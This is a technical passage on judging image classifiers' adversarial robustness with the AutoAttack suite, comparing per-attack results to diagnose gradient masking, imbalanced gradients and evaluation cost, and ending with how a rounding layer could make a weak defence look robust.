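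FAB-T uses the gradients of the same logits as APGD-T and targets the same nine classes, so the two should give similar results. FAB-T usually does slightly worse because it has to find a perturbation that fits within ε, and it tends to overestimate the distance a little. On the adversarially trained network in the section on FAB-T, robust accuracy under FAB fell from 65.8% at ε = 2/255 to 23.8% at 8/255, or 7 points per level on the 0–255 scale. At that rate, overestimating every distance by only 1% (0.08 of a level at ε = 8/255) raises the measured robust accuracy by roughly half a point.

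Square Attack makes up to 5,000 forward passes per image, while APGD-CE makes about 200 passes, forward and backward. Square Attack still does worse because each query tests a single square, whereas one gradient gives a direction for all 3,072 colour values. If the gradients are reliable, an attack that doesn't use them should do clearly worse, so a wide gap between Square Attack and APGD-T is reassuring.

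### Other norms, datasets and newer networks

The order is the same under the L2 norm, but the gaps change. On the five CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with ε = 0.5, APGD-CE was within 1.8 points of APGD-T, and the combined figure was identical to APGD-T's. Square Attack fell further behind. On Engstrom's L2 network, for example, it left 80.92% accuracy, compared with 69.24% for APGD-T.

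The gap between Square Attack and APGD-T also depends on the dataset. Square Attack was 4.6 and 5.8 points behind on two CIFAR-100 networks, but 19.1 points behind on an ImageNet network by Engstrom and colleagues (46.8% robust accuracy against 27.7%). Much of the difference is probably because an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR image, while the query budget is the same. MNIST networks don't follow the usual order. A suspicious gap should therefore be compared with results for the same dataset and norm.

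These networks date from 2020 or earlier. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 29 more recent networks from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy was 2.0 to 3.0 points higher under APGD-CE than under the full AutoAttack suite, and 0.9 to 1.8 points higher under FAB. The FAB gap is wider than in the older results, perhaps because this was the untargeted version. The tenth network combines two classifiers, and its APGD-CE gap was 6.5 points. The APGD-CE gap was 3.1 to 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 to 3.2 points on ImageNet, again except for a combination of classifiers. The usual gap between APGD-CE and the strongest attacks has hardly changed. The paper gives no separate figures for Square Attack.

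*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports per-attack results for a CIFAR-10 network meant to generate images as well as classify them. Robust accuracy was 64.46% under APGD-CE, 65.29% under APGD with the DLR loss and 70.72% under Square Attack. Those figures are ordinary if the DLR attack was untargeted, but robust accuracy under FAB was 90.52%. At least 26% of the test images withstood FAB but not APGD-CE, so the high FAB figure reflects a failed attack.

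### Why the four attacks together beat the best one

The combined figure equals APGD-T's only if APGD-T breaks every image that any other attack breaks. On the Mądry network, APGD-T breaks the most images of any single attack but misses 24 that other attacks break.

For some images, adversarial examples occupy such a small part of the threat model that finding one depends on where a search starts and which direction it takes. If three attacks each independently break 70 of 100 such images, any single attack leaves 30 unbroken, but all three together leave only about 3. The sets of images broken by real attacks overlap much more, especially when the attacks follow the same gradients, so the gain from combining them is smaller.

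Part of the gain comes from repeated attempts. Five runs of APGD-CE break 19 more images on the Mądry network than one run does, so a second run of APGD-T might also break some of the 24 images that the first missed. On the other three networks in the first table, the combined figure is lower than APGD-T's by seven images for Engstrom and one each for Rice and Carmon.

Xie and colleagues combined their own Probability Margin Attack (PMA), designed to raise the probability of the strongest wrong class above that of the correct class, with 16 other gradient-based attacks. On the nine ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, all 17 together brought robust accuracy only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than AutoAttack did. On such networks, AutoAttack therefore misses few images that other gradient-based attacks can break.

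### Adding the attacks one at a time

Melis and colleagues measured how much each attack adds by running AutoAttack's sequence in stages on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three of their networks are adversarially trained: a WideResNet-28-10 and a PreActResNet-18, both trained with extra images from diffusion models, and an XCiT-L12, which is a vision transformer. The fourth is a sparse ResNet-18 with the k-winners-take-all defence, whose gradients are misleading. At ε = 8/255, without random starts, they report these success rates:

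| Attacks run so far | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 0.286 | 0.388 | 0.403 | 0.643 |
| + APGD-T | 0.322 | 0.414 | 0.418 | 0.756 |
| + FAB-T | 0.322 | 0.414 | 0.419 | 0.756 |
| + Square Attack | 0.322 | 0.414 | 0.419 | 0.865 |

Melis and colleagues define the success rate as the share of test samples for which an attack finds an adversarial example. This leaves unclear whether images that the network misclassifies without an attack count as successes. They appear to, judging by the query counts. On the WideResNet, Square Attack adds 3,393 queries per test image. If its 322 successes include initial errors, 678 of the 1,000 images remained, and using the full 5,000 queries on each would add an average of 3,390 per test image. If the successes exclude initial errors, only about 600 images remained, and the average would be about 3,000.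 The same calculation works for the PreActResNet and the XCiT.

Xie and colleagues tested the same WideResNet on the full test set and measured 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 67.8% that Melis's success rate implies. Subtracting the success rate from one therefore gives robust accuracy. The results for the k-winners-take-all network are less clear, because 135 surviving images should add 675 queries per test image, but the reported increase is only 551. Perhaps the search sometimes stopped at an apparent success that the final check didn't confirm.

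For the three adversarially trained networks, adding APGD-T lowers robust accuracy by 1.5 to 3.6 points, and FAB-T and Square Attack together break at most one more image in a thousand. Under the L2 norm, APGD-T lowers it by 1.1 to 1.8 points, and the last two attacks add nothing. These figures are cumulative, so they don't show that FAB-T is weak when run alone.

With 1,000 images, the experiment could easily miss a small contribution. An attack that breaks no new images in the sample might still break up to 0.3% of all images (at 95% confidence). The 24 images that APGD-T missed on the Mądry network are 0.24% of the test set, which is below that limit.

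Melis and colleagues repeated the runs with random starting points and with Expectation over Transformation (EoT). Neither changed the final success rate on the three ordinary networks by more than 0.2 points. This is weak evidence about EoT, because turning it on added only about one query per image to APGD-CE, whereas averaging 20 gradients at every step would have added thousands. The networks are also deterministic, so EoT had no randomness to average out.

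### Where the time goes

The cost of AutoAttack has drawn complaints for years. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) calls the suite inefficient because it needs so many iterations. Melis and colleagues report the average number of forward and backward passes per image and the total time on one graphics card:

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet: passes | WideResNet: seconds | k-winners-take-all: passes | k-winners-take-all: seconds |
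|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 196 | 74 | 142 | 22 |
| + APGD-T | 1,440 | 556 | 629 | 193 |
| + FAB-T | 3,290 | 1,258 | 1,267 | 359 |
| + Square Attack | 6,683 | 2,449 | 1,818 | 672 |

On the WideResNet, Square Attack takes 49% of the running time, FAB-T 29%, APGD-T 20% and APGD-CE 3%. An image that survives every attack needs about 200 passes for APGD-CE, 1,800 for APGD-T, 2,700 for FAB-T and 5,000 for Square Attack, or 9,700 in all. The 678 surviving images account for about 98% of all passes. The suite is therefore slowest on robust networks, where the later attacks usually lower accuracy least.

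*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) identifies APGD-T as the main bottleneck instead. It counts backward passes, which Square Attack doesn't use, and measures how many of them APGD-T needs to break every image, so no unbroken images remain to use up the later attacks' budgets. It also proposes running a fast minimum-norm attack first and reports that this makes the suite up to twice as fast. That can help on a weak network, where the first attack removes many images. On the WideResNet it could save at most 2% of the passes, because the rest go to images that no attack breaks.

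### Should an evaluator use a shorter suite?

Melis and colleagues recommend running only APGD-CE and APGD-T on standard robust models, and the full suite when gradient obfuscation is suspected. On the WideResNet, this cuts the running time by 77% without changing the result. But the evaluator has to know beforehand which kind of network is being tested. On the k-winners-take-all network, the two APGD attacks alone leave 24.4% robust accuracy, nearly twice the 13.5% that remains after Square Attack.

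Robust accuracy there was 11.3 points lower under APGD-T than under APGD-CE, which would have warned an evaluator who knew the usual gaps. Such a gap doesn't always appear when the APGD attacks overestimate robustness. On Mądry's MNIST network, Croce and Hein found 90.57% robust accuracy under both APGD attacks and 88.56% under Square Attack.

Xie and colleagues propose a different pair of attacks, PMA and APGD-T. The pair took about a quarter of AutoAttack's time and gave a lower robust accuracy on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points. It is a good choice for a network with reliable gradients, but it can't check whether the gradients are reliable, because both attacks depend on them. PMA also computes its loss from softmax probabilities, so on a very confident network its gradient can round to zero, as the cross-entropy gradient does.

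Other evaluators keep most of the attacks but run them for fewer iterations. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, keeps Square Attack, and cuts iterations from 100 to 40. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. This error is small for most purposes but larger than the 0.4-point gap between the two most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Xie and colleagues tested.

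*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses all four attack types, but with only 10 iterations and five restarts for the gradient-based ones and 2,000 queries for Square Attack. It presents the mix of attacks as evidence that gradient masking did not cause its robustness gains. The low budgets weaken that evidence. With the square sizes in AutoAttack's code, Square Attack on a CIFAR-sized image would stop before trying any square smaller than five pixels wide, so it could miss adversarial examples that the normal run finds.

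If one attack must be dropped, FAB-T is a safer choice than Square Attack, because APGD-T already uses the same gradients and targets. However, FAB-T left a lower robust accuracy than APGD-T on five of the twelve irregular CIFAR-10 networks, by up to 2.4 points. Running FAB-T for fewer iterations may be better than dropping it. Croce and Hein found that a few steps of FAB are usually enough, though more steps help considerably in some cases.

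Square Attack can also run on a sample of the images that survive APGD-T. On the k-winners-take-all network it broke 109 of the 244 survivors, so a random sample of 50 would include about 22 that it can break. On the WideResNet, testing 50 survivors would take about 7% of Square Attack's usual time. A sample of 50 would easily detect a weakness as large as the k-winners-take-all network's, but if only 2% of the survivors were breakable, the sample would contain none of them 36% of the time.

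A short suite is therefore reasonable during development, when someone may evaluate dozens of versions of a network. The full suite is worth the time for the final published figure. On a network like the WideResNet, FAB-T and Square Attack would add a little over five hours to evaluate all 10,000 test images on one graphics card.

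## Breakdowns that point to gradient masking

Twelve of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at ε near 8/255 don't have the usual breakdown. The table gives the clearest cases and one MNIST network (in percent):

| Network | Unaltered | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | All four combined | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, no adversarial training | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
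| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 | 60.6 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Mądry, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure in a row is the closest to the true value. Which attacks failed is a clue to the cause, but it's rarely proof, because different faults can defeat the same attack.

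### Only APGD-CE fails

On the Pang network, APGD-CE leaves 89.48% of the images correctly classified and APGD-T leaves none. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, leaves 35.82%. Such an attack normally does several points worse than APGD-CE. Here it does 54 points better, so the cross-entropy gradient must be nearly useless on most images.

APGD-CE fails in the same way on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, where Croce and Hein showed that the logits are so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The rest of the breakdown is ordinary. FAB-T is within half a point of APGD-T, Square Attack is 6.8 points behind, and the combined figure is only 3 points below the published one. A defence whose cross-entropy gradient vanishes can therefore still have some robustness, but attacks that rely on cross-entropy can't measure it.

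Saturation is the likely explanation for the Pang network, but this is less certain because Croce and Hein didn't count its zero gradients. Five runs of APGD left 85.58% accuracy with cross-entropy and about 0.1% with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which uses the same logits without the softmax. The logits therefore have useful gradients, and the problem is the cross-entropy loss. Step size hardly mattered. Six versions of PGD with cross-entropy left between 85.67% and 86.23% accuracy, although the largest step was 20 times the smallest. Zero gradients would have this effect, because the attack wouldn't move at any step size. In the FAB experiments described earlier, rescaling the logits also made PGD work on a network by Pang and colleagues.

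Pang and colleagues also trained a version of their network adversarially, and its breakdown is a milder case. Its accuracy is 57.07% under APGD-CE, 43.50% under APGD-T, 44.06% under FAB-T and 49.73% under Square Attack. APGD-CE lowers accuracy by 24 points from 80.89% on unaltered images, so the gradient can't be zero on every image. It may be zero on some images, or nonzero but pointing in a poor direction. If dividing the logits by a constant doesn't strengthen APGD-CE, saturation isn't the cause.

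### APGD-CE and Square Attack fail together

Zhang and Wang trained their network with feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training that chooses perturbations by their effect on the network's internal features. They reported a robust accuracy of 60.6%. APGD-CE leaves 64.42% and Square Attack 59.12%, but the four attacks combined leave only 36.64%. An evaluator who compared only a PGD result with a gradient-free attack would have seen close agreement and might have ruled out masking.

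Four other CIFAR-10 networks have the same pattern: one by Zhang and Xu, one by Kim and Wang, and two by Wang and Zhang. Across all five networks, robust accuracy is 21 to 40 points higher under APGD-CE than under APGD-T, and 22 to 37 points higher under Square Attack than under APGD-T. On networks with the usual breakdown, these gaps are 0.5 to 3.9 points and 6.3 to 10.3 points, respectively.

Croce and Hein's results for five runs of each untargeted loss again help to separate the effect of the loss from that of the named targets:

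| Network | APGD-CE, one run | APGD-CE, five runs | Untargeted DLR, five runs | APGD-T, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, no adversarial training | 89.48 | 85.58 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon | 79.67 | 78.94 | 44.50 | 41.16 |
| Zhang and Wang | 64.42 | 62.03 | 48.96 | 37.29 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40 | 69.36 | 49.40 | 37.54 |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64 | 54.80 | 48.41 | 35.93 |
| Wang and Zhang, first network | 59.09 | 57.19 | 40.33 | 33.61 |
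| Wang and Zhang, second network | 69.62 | 67.77 | 36.58 | 29.73 |
| Ding | 50.12 | 49.36 | 50.26 | 41.74 |

On the feature scattering network, running APGD-CE four more times lowers robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Switching to the DLR loss lowers it by another 13.1 points, and adding specific target classes lowers it by another 11.7. The targeted attack has a slight advantage in this comparison because it runs nine times, once per target, instead of five. But four extra runs of APGD-CE gain only 2.4 points, so four extra runs with the DLR loss are unlikely to account for most of the 11.7.

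This distinguishes the feature scattering network from the Pang and Atzmon networks, where changing the loss closes nearly the whole gap and targeting lowers accuracy by at most another 3.3 points. On the network by Ding and colleagues, a mild case, changing the loss does not lower accuracy, but targeting lowers it by 8.5 points.

Saturation can't be the main cause here, because then any loss that avoids the softmax would work. The CW loss avoids it, but five runs of APGD with that loss still left the second Wang and Zhang network with about 64% robust accuracy, only 4 points less than with cross-entropy. The DLR loss lowered it to 36.58%.

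### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, proposed an explanation for networks of this kind. They start from the margin loss, which is the same as the CW loss. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla (z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla z_{\max} + \nabla (-z_y).$$

The gradient of a margin loss has two parts, one that raises the score of the strongest wrong class and one that lowers the score of the correct class. The gradients are imbalanced if one part is so much larger than the other that it pushes the search in a poor direction.

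Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has a single input value and two classes. The input is 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and 2. Suppose moving right lowers the correct class's score with a slope of 3, while moving left raises the wrong class's score with a slope of 1. The attack follows the sum of the two slopes, which points right, so it ends at 2, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that followed only the wrong class's score would have found the adversarial example at −2.

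To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues take only the colour values on which the two parts disagree about the direction. They add up the absolute net gradient separately for the values where the wrong class's part is larger and for those where the correct class's part is larger, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. Take five colour values with these gradients:

| Colour value | Wrong class's part | Correct class's part | Net gradient | Larger part |
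|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | (they agree) |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | −3 | correct class |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 4 | correct class |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −2 | correct class |
| 5 | −4 | 1 | −3 | wrong class |

The sums are 9 for the correct class and 3 for the wrong class, so the ratio is 3. Averaged over 1,000 test images, the ratio was much higher for several defences with this pattern than for an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training. But the ratio doesn't predict how far PGD will overestimate robustness. A network trained with the MART method had a higher ratio than Kim and Wang's, yet it was over 11 points more robust under Ma and colleagues' attack.

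A more direct test ran 20-step PGD with either the full margin loss or only one of its two parts, raising the wrong class's logit or lowering the correct class's logit. Using only one part should weaken the attack, and it did on a network with standard adversarial training. On the networks by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, Kim and Wang, and Wang and Zhang, only raising the wrong logit worked better than the full loss. Only lowering the correct logit gave nearly the same result as cross-entropy, which suggests that this part dominates the cross-entropy gradient too. In one example from the Zhang and Xu network, the margin loss was flat in the direction that lowers the correct logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction, so the attack could succeed by raising the correct logit.

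The attack that Ma and colleagues built on this, Margin Decomposition, spends its first 20 steps on one part of the loss and the remaining 80 on the whole. The part it starts with alternates between restarts. The table compares it with other attacks on two of the networks (robust accuracy in percent):

| Attack | Zhang and Wang | Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 69.35 | 73.05 |
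| PGD, margin loss | 69.56 | 73.12 |
| Untargeted APGD, DLR loss | 51.82 | 52.87 |
| Margin Decomposition, untargeted | 42.16 | 45.07 |
| PGD, margin loss with named targets | 43.37 | 66.30 |
| APGD-T | 37.29 | 37.53 |
| Margin Decomposition with named targets | 36.72 | 37.54 |

Splitting the loss explains only part of Margin Decomposition's 27-point gain over PGD on the Zhang and Wang network. PGD used a step size of ε/10, while Margin Decomposition starts at 2ε. In Croce and Hein's tests of the same network, PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 67.38% with a step size of ε/10 and 57.31% with 2ε, so the step size could account for about ten of the 27 points. The 20-step test changed only the loss, so it doesn't have this problem.

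Named targets were enough to fix the margin loss on the Zhang and Wang network but did little on the Zhang and Xu network, where APGD-T still succeeded. The formula of the DLR loss suggests a reason. For a correctly classified image, the derivative of the untargeted loss is

$$\frac{1}{z_y - z_{(3)}} \;\text{ for the runner-up and }\; -\frac{z_{(2)} - z_{(3)}}{(z_y - z_{(3)})^2} \;\text{ for the correct class.}$$

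If the wrong classes have nearly equal logits, the numerator of the DLR loss's derivative for the correct class is close to zero. With logits of 12, 5 and 4, the derivative is 0.125 for the runner-up and only −0.016 for the correct class, whereas the margin loss gives both the same weight. The DLR loss therefore shrinks the correct class's contribution, which is the dominant one. In the targeted version, the derivative for the correct class becomes positive when the target's logit is below the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits, so the attack tries to raise the correct class's score. Again, the step size may also have contributed, because PGD took much smaller steps than APGD-T.

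Nearly equal wrong logits are what label smoothing encourages. In ordinary training, the network should give the correct class a probability of 1. With label smoothing, the training target spreads part of that probability evenly over the other classes. The defences by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, and Wang and Zhang all use it. To test its effect, Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without it:

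| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, label smoothing | 48.09 | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 56.88 | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial, label smoothing | 59.10 | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Label smoothing raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD by 5.8 points, but its accuracy under the stronger attack did not improve. This is good evidence that label smoothing can inflate accuracy under PGD, but the effect is much smaller than the 27 points on the Zhang and Wang network, so something else in feature scattering probably contributes. Kim and Wang's method and Ding's don't use label smoothing. Both stop perturbing a training image once it reaches a set loss or crosses the decision boundary, and Ma and colleagues suspect that this also evens out the scores of the wrong classes.

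Ma and colleagues ran Square Attack only as part of AutoAttack and give no separate figure for it. Square Attack doesn't compute gradients, so imbalanced gradients can't misdirect it. But its failure on these networks may have a related cause, because it makes little progress where the margin is almost flat.

### Square Attack is the strongest

Square Attack lowers the accuracy of the network by Xiao and colleagues from 79.28% on unaltered images to 20.44%. APGD-T lowers it to 32.34% and APGD-CE to 39.99%, while FAB-T does not lower it. The network uses the k-winners-take-all activation, which keeps a fixed share of each layer's outputs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes this activation as a deliberate attempt to mask gradients.

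Suppose a layer has four outputs, 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and keeps only the two largest, setting the others to zero. The next layer receives 3.00, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a slight change to the image lowers the second output to 2.00 and raises the third to 2.01, the next layer receives 3.00, 0, 2.01 and 0 instead. A logit that adds the second value and subtracts the third then drops from 2.01 to −2.01. The gradient before the change implied a drop of only 0.01, all of it from the second output, and no effect from the third. An ordinary ReLU unit doesn't cause such jumps, because its output grows gradually from zero when it switches on.

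FAB-T is affected most because it uses the gradient to estimate where the decision boundary is. By the time the image has moved as far as the estimated boundary, a different set of outputs is active and the estimate no longer applies. Square Attack only compares the margin before and after each change, so it can use a sudden jump in the margin as easily as a gradual change.

APGD still breaks many images, but its success depends partly on the random starting point. Four more runs of APGD-CE lower robust accuracy on the Xiao network from 39.99% to 32.38%. On the four ordinary networks in the previous section, four more runs lowered it by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. If new starting points help this much, the gradient isn't reliably leading the search to the same adversarial examples.

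*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that earlier researchers had attacked the defence with 400 iterations of PGD, using averaging to estimate the gradient better. They also suspected that an attack using only queries would work, but didn't try one. Square Attack's result supports their suspicion, although a longer run showed that 20.44% robust accuracy is still too high.

A defence that rounds its inputs could also make Square Attack the strongest of the four. The defence's gradients would be zero, so accuracy under APGD-CE and APGD-T would stay close to accuracy on unaltered images, as it does under FAB-T on the Xiao network. But both APGD attacks succeed on about half the images or more against that network, which suggests that its gradients are misleading but not zero.

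### FAB-T and Square Attack fail while APGD succeeds

The network by Chan and colleagues keeps 58.13% accuracy under FAB-T and 71.43% under Square Attack, but only 0.53% under APGD-T. Because FAB-T and Square Attack have little in common, an evaluator who ran only those two might take the high figures as strong evidence of robustness.

Chan and colleagues trained the network so that its gradients with respect to the image resemble natural photographs. This training may be why FAB-T failed, though Croce and Hein give no reason. Ma and colleagues tested a version of the defence that adds adversarial training, and write that it makes the gradients much smaller. FAB-T uses the gradient's size to set the length of its steps, so it overshoots if the gradient is far smaller at the image than further along the path. This wouldn't affect APGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. The PGD results fit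 this explanation, since small steps worked better than large ones on this network, as one would expect if the gradient's direction is reliable.

A random component can produce a similar breakdown. Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM-0, a classifier that is also a generative model and makes slightly random predictions. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 7.19% under APGD-CE, 66.48% under FAB and 73.12% under Square Attack. Running the same input through a network several times would show whether its predictions are random. But randomness may not fully explain JEM-0's results, because Croce and Hein found that it had little influence on the network's output. FAB also failed on a newer network of this kind in the 2025 experiment described in the previous section.

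The two failures on the Chan network may have different causes, because Square Attack can fail where the other three attacks succeed. Croce and Hein tested an ensemble of three small networks from a 2019 paper by Pang and colleagues. At ε = 0.02, its accuracy was 0.18% under APGD-CE, 0.01% under APGD-T and 0.06% under FAB-T, but 88.55% under Square Attack.

The high figures under these two attacks don't cast doubt on the Chan network's combined figure of 0.26%.

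### Is Square Attack's lead on MNIST a sign of masking?

Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. Square Attack was the strongest on eight of them and tied with APGD-T at 0% on the ninth, a network by Taghanaki and colleagues that kept 30.50% accuracy under APGD-CE. These are the results for the other eight:

| Network | APGD-CE, one run | APGD-CE, five runs | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack |
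|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 95.32 | 94.58 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 |
| Gowal | 94.79 | 93.81 | 93.93 | 97.03 | 92.88 |
| TRADES | 93.60 | 93.14 | 93.58 | 94.62 | 92.97 |
| Ding | 94.58 | 93.51 | 94.62 | 95.37 | 91.42 |
| Atzmon | 99.10 | 98.79 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 |
| Mądry | 90.57 | 89.40 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 |
| Jang | 94.05 | 92.45 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 |
| Wong | 86.68 | 84.74 | 86.34 | 88.28 | 83.07 |

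If Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack on CIFAR-10, that would be a serious warning of gradient masking. The same result is weaker evidence on MNIST, because gradient masking means that gradients are useless to an attacker, and they are clearly useful on most of the MNIST networks. On the Mądry network, for example, five runs of APGD-CE break 913 images, while Square Attack breaks 997.

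The network by Zhang, Chen and colleagues allows a more exact check, because its certified lower bound and its AutoAttack result put its true robust accuracy between 93.32% and 93.96%. Five runs of APGD-CE give 94.58%, which is 0.62 to 1.26 points too high. The gradients on this network cause the attack to miss a few adversarial examples, but they don't hide a broken defence.

Square Attack also has some advantages on MNIST that are unrelated to masking. An MNIST image has only 784 pixel values, so 5,000 queries allow more than six per value, compared with fewer than two on CIFAR-10. Square Attack also always changes pixels by the full ε. As the section on FAB-T described, the nearest adversarial example for many MNIST images is at a distance close to 0.3, so an attack that uses slightly less than the full ε will miss some of these examples. This would also explain why FAB-T, which tends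 to overestimate distances, is the weakest attack on every network in the table except Atzmon's.

Running APGD-CE more times reduces Square Attack's lead over it. With five runs of APGD-CE, the lead shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.8 on the Mądry network and from 0.6 to 0.2 on the TRADES network. On the network by Jang and colleagues, Square Attack remains 4.5 points ahead of APGD-CE and 4.2 points ahead of five runs with the untargeted DLR loss, so masking is more plausible there. A lead of a point or two is normal for an MNIST network, but one that remains large after several restarts needs further tests.

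### A 2026 example: training by reinforcement learning

Recent papers rarely report a separate figure for each attack, but Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) appear to do so in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a class partly at random and gets a reward if the class is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD with an L2 limit of 7.0, compared with 5.00% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

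Most of this robustness was illusory. When Zou and colleagues altered images to fool the ordinary network and tested the network trained by reinforcement learning on them, its accuracy fell to 8.29%. Its accuracy was 48.84% on images altered to fool it directly, so PGD had missed adversarial examples that existed. Zou and colleagues attribute this to small gradients whose direction keeps changing. The cosine similarity between successive PGD gradients was about 0.8 on the ordinary network, but low and sometimes negative (about −0.2) on the network trained by reinforcement learning.

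For AutoAttack, Zou and colleagues report 16.71% after APGD-CE, 13.73% after both APGD-T and FAB-T, and 11.96% after Square Attack. These figures are probably cumulative, although they don't say so. In all twelve of their rows, which cover four training methods on three datasets, the FAB-T figure equals the APGD-T figure, and no figure is higher than the one before it. Attacks run separately would hardly ever agree so closely. It would therefore be a mistake to compare this row with those in the first table.

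If the reported accuracies are cumulative, Square Attack lowered this network's accuracy by 1.8 points, well above the 0.2 points at which AutoAttack prints a warning. But it also lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 2.0 points, so the drop isn't specific to reinforcement learning. The largest drop, 3.0 points, was on a network trained with both reinforcement learning and adversarial examples. Zou and colleagues present that network as their strongest defence, so its final accuracy of 32.41% is the result to treat with the most caution.

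### How badly each attack can fail

Croce and Hein compare the attacks by their worst failure, the largest gap between an attack's robust accuracy and that of the best single attack on the same network. They report a gap of less than 12 points for APGD-T, 59 for FAB-T, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD-CE. The figure for Square Attack leaves out the 2019 Pang ensemble, which appears only in their appendix. With it, the gaps are:

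| Attack | Largest gap, in points | Network |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-T | 11.9 | Xiao |
| FAB-T | 58.8 | Xiao |
| Square Attack | 88.5 (70.9 without the ensemble) | Pang ensemble, ε = 0.02 |
| APGD-CE | 89.5 | Pang, no adversarial training |

On this evidence, APGD-T would be the safest choice for an evaluator who could run only one attack. The measure makes every attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because it compares each one with the best of the four rather than with the true robust accuracy. On the Xiao network, accuracy under APGD-T is 11.9 points higher than under Square Attack, but 13.8 points higher than the combined figure, which is itself too high.

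### From pattern to likely cause

The table below covers deterministic networks under the L-infinity norm, with each attack run separately on every test image. All rows except the last assume CIFAR-10.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE leaves far more than the other three attacks, which are in their usual order | The cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero because the logits are far apart | The cross-entropy gradient is nonzero but points in a poor direction |
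| APGD-CE and Square Attack both leave at least 20 points more than APGD-T and FAB-T | Imbalanced gradients, often after training with label smoothing | A distorted loss surface on which only very large steps work |
| Square Attack leaves the least, and FAB-T leaves almost every image unbroken | Jumps in the network's output that the gradient doesn't reflect | Zero gradients, if both APGD attacks also leave almost every image unbroken |
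| Both APGD attacks leave almost nothing, while FAB-T and Square Attack leave more than half | The network isn't robust, and FAB-T and Square Attack failed; the gradient's size may have misled FAB-T | A random component that the evaluator overlooked |
| On MNIST, Square Attack leaves the least, by a few points | A normal result for MNIST, where Square Attack has more queries per pixel and uses the full ε | Masking, if the lead stays large after several restarts of APGD |

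## Masking that the breakdown does not show

A breakdown can reveal masking only if at least one of the four attacks still works. In the previous section, one usually did. For example, APGD-T worked on the networks with imbalanced gradients. If all four attacks miss the same adversarial examples, the breakdown can look normal on a network that isn't robust.

### A recipe for fooling the suite

In 2020, reviewers of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* cited AutoAttack as a counterexample to the paper's main claim that evaluators have to design attacks for each defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues replied that AutoAttack had left the k-winners-take-all network with 19% robust accuracy, while their own attack reduced it to 0%. They also described how to build a weak defence that AutoAttack can't break, by taking a network on which FAB and Square Attack fail and adding a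 component that hides the gradients from PGD, such as a layer that rounds its inputs.

The paper describes both FAB and Square Attack as query-based, but FAB uses gradients, so the rounding layer stops it too. The original network therefore only has to resist Square Attack, which makes the recipe easier than the paper suggests.

The network by Chan and colleagues is a suitable starting point. Suppose its designers add a layer that rounds every colour value to the nearest of the 256 usual levels. CIFAR-10 images already consist of these levels, so no prediction on an unaltered image changes. Square Attack shifts values by exactly 8 levels, or to the end of the range, so its result doesn't change either. But the layer's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the three gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow. The second row shows what one would expect (in percent):

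| Chan network | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| With a rounding layer | about 94 | about 94 | about 94 | about 71 | about 71 |

Adding the rounding layer makes the network hardly more robust. An attacker can compute the perturbation without the layer and then round the result, which changes each value by at most half a level.

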